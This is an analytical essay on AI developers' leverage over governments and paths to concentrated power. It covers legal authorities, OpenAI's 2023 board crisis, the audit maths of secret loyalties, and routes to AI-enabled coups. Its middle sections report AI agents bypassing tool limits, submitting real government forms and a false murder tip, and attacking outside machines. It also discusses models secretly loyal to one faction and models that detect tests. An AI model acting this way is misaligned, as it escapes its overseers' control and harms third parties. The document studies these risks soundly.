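| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A developer stops dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Requires a national emergency over a threat from abroad, and exempts informational materials |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A communications company closes its facilities or hands over their use | For networks that run on cables, requires war or a threat of war; untested on AI data centres |
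| Nationalisation by act of Congress | The owners give up the company, its weights or its data centres | Compensation, and staff can resign |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most likely of these to force a developer to serve a customer, and Hegseth raised it during his dispute with Anthropic. A company that gets a priority order must normally accept it and fill it ahead of other work. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for an item it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were regular terms, and that Claude without them was a product it did not sell. The government could have replied that usage limits are not terms of sale in the ordinary sense, and no court has settled the question.

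The same rules generally let a company refuse to supply something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that keeps its best model internal might therefore have stronger grounds to refuse a priority order than one that sells it to a few partners. This protection is weak because the executive branch wrote the rules and could change them.

The president may also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities under the act, which could include space in data centres. To control the civilian market this way, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs otherwise without serious disruption. President Biden used the act's survey powers in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the act's powers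 expire unless Congress renews them.

A president probably could not nationalise a developer without Congress. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful because neither Congress nor the Constitution authorised it. Congress can give that authority. President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a wartime law, and the government returned them to their owners in 1920.

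The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation if it nationalised a company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion shortly before the June dispute, so buying the whole company would cost about as much as a year of American defence spending. A copy of one model's weights should cost far less. But officials could not make the company's researchers stay to build the next model, so nationalisation would secure the current model more reliably than it would preserve the company's lead.

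Other governments can also block models in their own markets. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market, but it cannot make an American company offer one there.

### Whether legal authority prevailed

The June case is good evidence that a government can still stop a developer. Anthropic thought the order was wrong and had just released its most capable model to a huge number of customers, but it shut the model down in under five hours. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Even if the company disagreed with Lutnick's legal reading, it had reason to comply, because defying him while a court decided could have been ruinous.

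But Anthropic was unusually willing to comply. Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks. The company was also preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to avoid a long fight. A developer with a secret model and executives willing to break the law would be a much harder test.

The order also did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using both models, while the company's customers had access to neither, so it widened the gap between the developer and everyone else. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts think this is impossible with current methods, and although the government could veto a release, it eventually settled for a better filter.

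Officials had reasons to settle too. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a leading model could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. The Stimson Center adds that foreign governments now have a reason to choose Chinese models. The government's legal authority prevailed for 18 days over a company that chose to obey, but using it also had drawbacks for the government.

### Whether power passed to a few officials

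On another reading, a few officials took over a decision that a few executives had been making. Lutnick signed the letter, Bessent had been leading the response to Mythos, and PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that the president agreed to act. Commerce did not publish the letter, and voters had no part in the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the public cannot judge the threat when such orders are private, and that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

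Anthropic still decided what to build, what to charge and which users to propose, and officials gained a say in which of those users to accept. When both must approve a user, an executive can't easily give a dangerous model to a friend whom officials distrust, and an official can't easily order the developer to serve an ally. But either side can also exclude a user whom the other would accept, such as a newspaper that has offended the president or a researcher who competes with the developer.

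Officials also appear to have relied on companies for the technical facts. Their alarm began with a report from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The order stayed in force while Anthropic ran tests to show that the report was less serious than officials believed, and Anthropic then built the fix. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that the government should have authority over AI because a referee must be separate from the players. In June, however, the government depended on the companies it was overseeing for most of its evidence.

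Officials did not depend entirely on them. The government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls. CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI reached that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, officials either did not hear of it or gave it less weight than a call from a chief executive. Jassy had no formal say over who could use Fable 5, and it is unclear whether he expected the call to have that effect.

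## Formal control, real control and apparent control

Andy Jassy had no right to decide who could use Fable 5, but officials who had that right acted on what he told them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this situation, in which the person with formal authority (the right to decide) knows less than someone else, who may end up with the real authority. Its opening examples include shareholders with limited control over their board and a president who actually controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

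### How a subordinate comes to decide

In the model, a principal, such as a board, hires an agent, such as a manager, to find a project and carry it out. All the projects look the same at first, and each side would suffer badly from at least one of them, so neither wants to pick blindly. The principal has probability $E$ of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the agent, with probability $e$.

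An informed principal picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because she expects it to be better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The agent therefore effectively decides with probability

$$(1-E)\,e$$

| | Principal decides | Agent decides | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E=0.9$, $e=0.5$ | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
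| $E=0.1$, $e=0.9$ | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The principal could overrule the agent at any time in both cases. In the second case, she rarely has a reason to, and the agent runs the organisation.

How much she loses depends on how far the two want the same things. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her and his is worth $100\alpha$ to her on average. Leaving aside the cost of finding things out, she can expect

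$$100\,\bigl[E+(1-E)\,e\,\alpha\bigr]$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.9, she gets 94.5 in the first case and 82.9 in the second, so she loses little by being ignorant. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, she gets 90.5 and 18.1.

Fixing $E$ and $e$ like this is a simplification. In the full model, both depend on what each side stands to gain and how burdensome it finds investigating. The agent puts in less effort the more often he expects the principal to overrule him, so $e$ falls as $E$ rises. A principal who checks everything gains control but loses the agent's initiative, and may do better to leave some things unchecked. Aghion and Tirole show that subordinates gain real authority when their superior has too much to supervise or too little time to investigate.

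### From managers to AI systems

Some of this applies well to AI oversight. If a committee can properly examine 100 decisions a week and its AI systems make 1,000, $E$ is at most 0.1. If the systems are also usually well informed, the committee is in the second row of the table, regardless of the powers in its charter.

The trade-off between checking and initiative mostly disappears with AI, though. Checking an AI system's work doesn't reduce its initiative, so its owner has less reason to hold back. Checking is still limited by the time and understanding of the people who do it, and by the delay it causes, since a rival that checks less will move faster.

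Two of the model's assumptions are more dangerous to apply to AI. The first is that the principal approves an action before the agent takes it, whereas AI agents often act without asking. Aghion and Tirole also consider a variant in which the agent goes ahead and the principal can stop him later at a cost. She then intervenes only when the expected harm exceeds that cost, and she can't make a leaked secret private again.

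The other assumption is that the agent's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. This makes it sensible for her to approve proposals she doesn't understand. If an AI system might recommend something disastrous, an uninformed owner should sometimes refuse everything, but then gets no use out of the system. The owner also has to know roughly how large $\alpha$ is. The model treats $\alpha$ as known, but with AI it is often uncertain.

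### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI. Investors and staff had no vote on who sat on the board. On 17 November four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody seriously disputed their legal right to do so.

Three days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of those four directors gave up their seats.

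Part of the story fits the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board that learns about its company's most important product that way has a low $E$, and Altman must have had real authority over most of what OpenAI did. But the model does not explain the outcome of the crisis. The directors thought they knew enough and used their formal authority to overrule him, and the model predicts that a principal who does this will win.

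The basic model leaves out the subordinate's option to quit. Aghion and Tirole explain that they don't need it because, in their set-up, the superior's choice never leaves the subordinate worse off than having no project. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, expected to be much worse off, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

Emerson's account of dependence explains this case better. The board needed the staff, and the staff had an unusually good alternative in Microsoft, which owned the computers OpenAI used and had a licence to much of its technology. This gave the staff and Microsoft leverage over the board, which would have had much less to fear from researchers who scattered to look for work. The directors still had the right to stand firm and let the staff leave, which might even have been compatible with a duty to humanity rather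 than to shareholders.

This case is awkward for the view that leaders' need for human cooperation keeps them in check, because several hundred employees protected Altman from the board that was supposed to check him. If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's research, their letter would have carried less weight, and the board could have replaced him more easily. But if Altman had controlled the AI systems and the board had not, he could have ignored the board more easily. Automation would have shifted leverage from the staff to whoever could actually give the AI orders.

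### What OpenAI's board can do now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI says that its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in Delaware News (2025), only the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the nonprofit as having sole power to do both, but the campaign group Not For Private Gain calls its right to fire directors "non-exclusive". The group's description is closer to the official wording, under which others might be able to remove a director whom the nonprofit wants to keep. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit keeps control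 as long as it holds a special class of shares.

On paper, the nonprofit has strong control over safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, and the corporation's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. Two attorneys general have also secured these commitments, so a board in a dispute with its chief executive could seek their help, whereas the 2023 board had to rely largely on itself.

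Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay to a release, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports the testimony, opposed the restructuring and is critical of OpenAI, but counts this as encouraging.

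The group is more worried about what the committee knows. Its members are part-time, and there is no public sign that anyone works for the nonprofit full-time on overseeing the company. In July 2026 some 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It has not been made public whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs, but the committee gets its information from the company, so it can hardly be better informed than the company is.

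The nonprofit is also not very independent of the business it controls. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had promised to add a second such director within a year of the restructuring, but had not done so with about a month left. Even with perfect information and fully separate boards, the directors would face the same problem as in 2023, because the staff can still leave. The biggest change since then has been to the directors' formal authority, which the 2023 board did not lack.

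### Secret loyalties

OpenAI's employees sided with Altman publicly, whereas an AI system with a secret loyalty would be secretly disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its user. Forethought compares such a system to a spy who does their ordinary job well and waits to betray their employer until the betrayal matters most.

A buyer could easily believe it controls an AI system that has a hidden loyalty to someone else. Suppose a ministry runs such a system on its own computers, and the system follows every ordinary order and passes every test. The ministry has formal authority over the system and appears to have real authority too. But if the hidden loyalty affects the system's behaviour only in a rare situation, such as a constitutional crisis, years of good service are almost no evidence of what the system will do then. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ministry thinks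 $\alpha$ is high because it has only seen projects on which its interests and the hidden master's coincide.

A secret loyalty is a different worry from the Pentagon's about Anthropic, which had stated its two limits in a contract. It also differs from the weakened answers that Claude Fable 5 briefly gave some AI researchers. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) felt that a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't, but Anthropic had disclosed the practice in its documentation, so it was not secret.

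Forethought thinks a developer's own executives are the most likely people to create a secret loyalty, though it also lists officials, senior employees and foreign states. In 2025 it judged that giving a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because the work would involve many people and the resulting deception would be crude. It worries more about what happens once AI does the research, when there would be few human witnesses and one generation of disloyal systems could help build the next. Even if an army tested a system carefully when buying it, the test might come several generations too late to catch the loyalty being introduced.

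It is unclear whether auditors could catch such a system. Forethought argues that they may be at a disadvantage because they may have weaker AI than the developer they are auditing, or too little access to the model's internal workings and training data. It does not assume that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one, because detection methods will improve too.

The published research is only partly reassuring. In January 2026 Anthropic listed a study titled "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", which tested its audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company. An overt saboteur should be easier to catch than one that behaves well until a particular moment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. In one unexpected result there, models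 prone to reasoning about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Those that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative. However, that study concerned ordinary misbehaviour, and a system that someone had trained to pass tests might not follow the same pattern.

A little probability shows how much depends on the quality of the audit. Let $p$ be the chance that a system has a secret loyalty before anyone audits it, and $d$ the chance that the audit would find one. Assume that the audit never accuses an innocent system. If the system passes, the remaining chance is

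$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}$$

If $p$ is 1%, an audit that catches 90% of loyalties lowers it to about 0.1%, and one that catches half lowers it to 0.5%. An audit that catches only 10% leaves it at 0.9%, so the buyer has learned almost nothing but may feel much safer. Nobody knows $d$ for the cases that matter, because researchers can measure it only on loyalties they have planted themselves, and a serious plotter would presumably try harder to hide one.

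### What Claude did without being told

A system can also escape its owner's control without serving anyone else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described four kinds of action that Claude models should not have taken. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

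The case that drew most attention was a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing. It filled in the page's form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page did not describe a suspect. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

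An unreleased Claude model submitted a real government form after losing the practice copy it was supposed to use. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in, but not submitting forms. From the transcript, Anthropic believes Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says its view may change with further analysis. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several times anyway, because it expected one more confirmation page.

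None of this looks like a bid for power. Anthropic calls most of it "persistence". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes the company as defining this as Claude working around a restriction when it can't finish a task, instead of stopping. The AI models were mostly doing their job by means that their owner would have vetoed, but nobody was in a position to veto them. In the model's terms, $E$ was close to zero for each step. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and the police heard about it nine days later. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable".

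Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. An outside firm supplied the exercises, and a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet although their instructions said they had no access. Anthropic traced the attacks to "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard evidence that Claude was on the real internet, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes the oldest case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its practice target and tried eight times to quit the exercise. When it couldn't quit, it looked for another way to finish and broke into a stranger's machine.

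Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control comes in levels, so someone can lose it over a detail and keep it over what matters more. On that view, Anthropic lost control of what its models did on particular websites but not of the models themselves. Once it found the problem, it stopped the test that had produced the tip, cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began to change its training. The Philadelphia police, who had never agreed to take part, had less control than Anthropic at every level.

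The report is good evidence that a developer's leaders can be wrong for months about what their systems are doing, but weak evidence that the systems would defy them. Anthropic also chose what to publish, and outsiders can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many millions of actions went as intended. The delay should worry anyone who hopes to rule through AI, because a ruler who learns what the systems have been doing only after ten weeks is not commanding them in any useful sense.

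### Why power won through AI might not last

Forethought describes an extreme case of this, in which people who don't realise their AI systems are misaligned might use them to stage a coup. The coup could succeed until the systems took power for themselves. Obviously misaligned systems would pose less of this danger, because hardly anyone would dare to use them.

Like a buyer, a plotter may struggle to verify whom an AI system is loyal to. An executive who orders AI systems to build secretly loyal successors has to trust the first systems to make those successors loyal to the executive and not to someone else. Checking would require either experts, who would then know about the plot, or more AI, which might have the same defect. Involving fewer people also leaves fewer who could notice that something has gone wrong.

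Replacing people with copies of one model changes the kind of betrayal a ruler has to fear. Suppose a ruler has ten human commanders, each with an independent 10% chance of turning. At least one will turn with probability

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$$

but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If ten copies of one AI system command the troops and always behave alike, there is a 90% chance of no trouble at all, and a 10% chance that the ruler loses the entire army at once. Real cases would lie somewhere in between. Copies in different situations may act differently, and human officers watch one another, so they often change sides together. Still, a ruler with human commanders can usually find someone to set against a traitor, and a ruler who has dismissed them all can't.

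If a small group used AI to seize a country and then lost control of its systems, power would not automatically return to voters or courts. It might pass to an engineer who had kept access to the systems, or to nobody. Chin and colleagues point out that AI can cause enough disruption for people to lose control without any AI gaining it. The risk of losing control will not necessarily deter a plotter, since the people most likely to attempt a takeover are those most confident that their systems obey them.

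### When belief in a firm's power exceeds the fact

A firm can also seem more powerful than it is. Officials decide what to concede based on what they believe, so their mistaken belief benefits the firm until somebody tests it.

In the earlier bargaining example, the best system was worth 100 to a government, the next best was worth 60, switching cost 15, and the supplier got concessions worth 27.5. If the best system is really worth only 70 but the government still believes it is worth 100, the supplier still gets 27.5, although an informed government would have conceded only 12.5. More than half of the supplier's leverage then comes from the government's mistake. Secrecy about capabilities helps such a mistake persist.

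Reputation is the most respectable source of this kind of leverage. Claude Mythos was ahead in hacking when Anthropic announced it, even if many of the flaws it found were less serious than first rated. An official who has seen a company be right about hacking may also believe its claims about political forecasting or weapons design, where there are no comparable tests.

Alarming claims can have a similar effect. A developer that warns about its own model also implies that the model is very good, and customers and ministries may want access to it. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer and company founder, told SC Media that AI vendors who try to use incidents for marketing and fundraising "are playing with fire", because prosecutors may have to act on a victim's complaint. Kolochenko did not name any company that had done this.

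It is hard to tell an honest warning from a boast, since both may use the same words, but it helps to consider what harm the warning did to the company. Anthropic's October report drew a rebuke from a police department, and on the same day the Trump administration said it was requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. A company that only wanted to look formidable would be unlikely to publicize a murder tip that ended up in a spam folder. That suggests the disclosure was sincere, although the police would probably have published something once they knew.

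Exaggeration may also lead a government to act against a firm instead of making concessions to it. Anthropic spent the spring of 2026 explaining that a model like Mythos was too dangerous for general release. In June, officials treated a way around Fable 5's safeguards as an emergency and shut the model off over what Anthropic considered a few minor flaws. People who believe a product is a weapon are more likely to confiscate it than to bargain over it, though the officials might have reacted the same way without the earlier warnings.

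Bluffs are riskier because they name something the firm will do. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act and would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, publicly called this blackmail, and within two days Altman said the company had no plans to leave. The threat was conditional, so it may have been a clumsy statement of a real legal worry. Either way, officials learned that OpenAI wanted the European market more than it had first suggested.

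The effect of a failed threat can be large. Suppose that officials think there is a 50% chance that a firm can do them harm worth 100, and that it demands a concession worth 20. They should give in, since the expected harm is 50. Imagine that they refuse anyway. A firm with the power it claims would carry out its threat nine times in ten, and a weak one would manage it one time in ten. If nothing happens, the chance that the firm is strong falls to

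$$\frac{0.5\times 0.1}{0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.9}=0.1$$

The expected harm from the next threat is 18, including the small chance that a weak firm succeeds, so officials should refuse the next demand for 20 as well. A strong firm that failed through bad luck would also lose its leverage. Firms with an inflated reputation therefore have good reason to keep their threats vague or to let other people make the predictions.

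Governments also bluff about their authority. Pete Hegseth's boycott order alarmed Anthropic's customers until a judge found that he had no authority to give it. A contractor who gets a similar order in future will probably consult a lawyer before complying.

OpenAI's employees never had to carry out their threat to move to Microsoft. Nobody knows how many of the 700 would have left, and the board gave in without finding out. The chief executive returned, and his power from then on was as real as if they had all gone.

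Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. If he is right, a plotter who convinces the army that he controls its autonomous weapons may not need to fire them, or even to control them. But the army has to keep believing him after he gives his first order. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB were among the leaders of a coup that put tanks on the streets of Moscow. The expected assault on the Russian parliament never came, and the coup collapsed within three days.

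## From leverage to political power

The plotters in Moscow in 1991 wanted the whole state. Most people with leverage over a government want much less, and small gains are harder to recognise than coups, since a minister who gives way to a company can always say that the company had the better argument. The possible outcomes, from least to most severe, are:

| Outcome | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
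|---|---|---|
| Influence over a decision | Officials do something a small group wants | They had planned otherwise, and changed course because of what the group could give or withhold |
| Lasting influence over the rules | The group shapes or blocks the laws meant to bind it | It keeps getting its way after elections and changes of staff, against officials who want something else |
| Backsliding | People already in office remove checks on their power | Courts, legislatures or election officials lose powers they used to have, or the government ignores rulings against it |
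| AI-enabled coup | Someone seizes the state illegitimately, with AI in place of human supporters | They hold power although the soldiers and officials they would once have needed refused to help, or never had the chance to refuse |

Donations and dinners with presidents don't meet even the lowest of these standards. They are evidence of access, which sometimes gets people nothing.

When a group does prevail, the reason may be its money rather than its AI. A rough check is to imagine the same people with the same fortune but no AI. If they would still have prevailed, their power came from wealth.

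### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks with opposite aims spent heavily on the November 2026 US midterm elections. Both used super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table combines fundraising figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) with results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

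| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main sponsors | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; other safety advocates |
| Raised by September | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
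| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time of the report | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's record looks better than it is, because many of its candidates had safe seats. If 80% of the 48 candidates would have won without help, about 38 would have gone to Congress without the group's money, which then gained it two or three seats.

Leading the Future's most prominent success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in June. The group spent $8 million on the race, but Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, so money alone doesn't explain the result. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly after the victory that Brockman dropped plans to donate another $25 million. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported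 state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

Nearly all of this power comes from wealth. The crypto industry's super PAC spent $166 million, more than both AI networks combined, without controlling any frontier AI. Elon Musk, who controls a frontier AI developer, spent more than $445 million. About $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, who lost almost every statewide race, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

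AI companies could spend far more. Anthropic's $40 million is about what it spent on compute and infrastructure every nine hours in the third quarter of 2026. But two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI will do society more harm than good, and a candidate may lose more votes by being associated with AI companies than the advertisements win. The money may have more effect after the election, because stopping a bill in Congress takes fewer allies than passing one. A legislator who had favoured regulation and turned against it after receiving help would be evidence of that.

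A developer could use its control of AI to influence an election by giving one party a much better model than its opponents had, or by training a popular chatbot to favour a candidate. Chatbots have moved opinions by several points in experiments, but no evidence has emerged that a developer did either of these things in 2026.

### Executives at the G7 summit

On 17 June 2026, five days after the United States had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models, the leaders of the G7 countries had a working lunch with AI executives at Évian-les-Bains in France. Ya Libnan's *New global order* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that President Trump sat between OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and President Macron between Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Altman also met separately with many of the national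 leaders, who repeatedly told him that they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners.

The seating plan does not establish the article's conclusion that the companies are now the equivalent of nation-states. Benioff does not run a frontier developer, and *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) also lists the heads of smaller AI companies such as Mistral and Cohere among the guests. What the leaders said to Altman is better evidence. Presidents don't normally ask a rich banker to promise continued service, so the executives' standing here came from what they controlled. Even so, the cut-off that worried the leaders had come from Washington. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries should diversify, one of the ways Emerson expected a dependent party to restore the balance.

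The executives also made requests. Altman asked for an international forum to set testing standards, Hassabis for an American-led standards body, and Amodei for a promise that democracies would not split over AI. Altman also urged the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine", according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. Altman may have been sincere, but a company that sells worldwide would also rather meet one set of standards than dozens. Press accounts of the lunch report no concession by any government, so the lunch is evidence of access and some dependence, but not of influence over a decision.

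### The accord of 29 September

Three months later, AI executives helped write a policy, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump at the White House. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord had no timetable, but that the companies agreed to the dates below on 3 December.

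| Layer | First deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, in training and in use | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| A company team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor that tests them independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
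| An independent committee of the board that reads the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord names no agency to supervise compliance, sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require anyone to publish the auditors' reports. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed the dates with the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, who handled the Pentagon's side of its dispute with Anthropic.

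The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding". Existing law still applies. Andrew Ferguson, another vice chair of the task force, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned might therefore face legal trouble for deceiving the public, but not for breaking the accord.

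The accord's defenders reasonably argue that detailed technical rules could be out of date within months, whereas a duty to have working controls and let an outsider test them should last longer. Banks and listed companies already work this way. A board committee also lets bad news bypass executives who want to release a product. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and Musk said that companies grading each other's homework was much better than each grading its own, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). Musk's comparison is loose, since each company will hire its own auditor. The accord was also a real change for the administration. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026).

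Critics quoted in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* want legal liability and binding regulation. AP notes that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to in the accord.

The controls have another gap where concentration of power is concerned. They are meant to ensure that a model behaves as intended, with particular attention to biological and chemical threats and to hacking. A model that followed a chief executive's instructions to help manipulate a legislature would be behaving as intended. The board committee might object if it found out, but the accord doesn't require the auditor to check for such use.

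### Who shaped the accord

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the pledge to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner the week before the signing. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then circulated a draft and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. Microsoft's head and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

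In mid-August, Zuckerberg told Trump that he opposed a stricter plan, according to a Politico report summarised in Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*. That plan would have created an independent body, modelled on the one that polices American stockbrokers, to test advanced models before release. Hassabis and some senior officials supported the plan. Six weeks later, Trump signed Zuckerberg's voluntary text instead.

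This is the best evidence from 2026 that an AI executive influenced a decision, but it is incomplete. Trump already disliked regulation, so Zuckerberg may only have reinforced that view. The White House was also considering a looser, voluntary scheme that Sacks had proposed and Musk supported.

Access to Trump and agreement with him explain who prevailed better than control of the best AI does. Meta's models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives had both argued for government guardrails and got a weaker text than they had asked for. There is no sign that Zuckerberg threatened to withhold anything. Still, he had something to offer mainly because he and the other signatories run the companies that the accord is about.

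Lasting influence over the rules would require more than the accord, which any signatory or the next president can ignore. Democrats won the House in November, and several promised to use their new majority against the industry. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress did so on the companies' terms, and the law displaced stricter state laws against the wishes of most legislators, that would be much stronger evidence of lasting influence.

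### Routes to backsliding and coups

Forethought describes several ways AI could help someone take over a state. They rest on the earlier premises about replacing human cooperation, and each needs somewhat different capabilities. In April 2025, Forethought judged that AI was still far too weak for this. The third column updates that judgement.

| Route | What AI would have to do | What is still missing in late 2026 | Who is best placed |
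|---|---|---|---|
| Backsliding | Do officials' work obediently, watch opponents, advise on strategy | AI that can run whole agencies or reliably plan politics over years | Head of state |
| Conventional coup with AI's help | Plan the coup and convince officers that it has already succeeded | An army whose officers all rely on one AI adviser | Senior officers |
| Orders to obedient military AI | Replace soldiers and obey one person | Fully autonomous forces on a large scale | Head of state or senior officers |
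| Secret loyalty in military AI | The same, while passing inspections | Those forces, and a hidden loyalty proven to survive good audits | A developer's executives |
| Hacking military AI | Take over or disable many defended systems at once | Those forces, and proven success against strong defences | Whoever has the best hacking AI to themselves |
| Secret build-up of weapons | Design and make them with hardly any people | Robots and factories that can do without human workers | An executive with a large industrial base, or a head of state |

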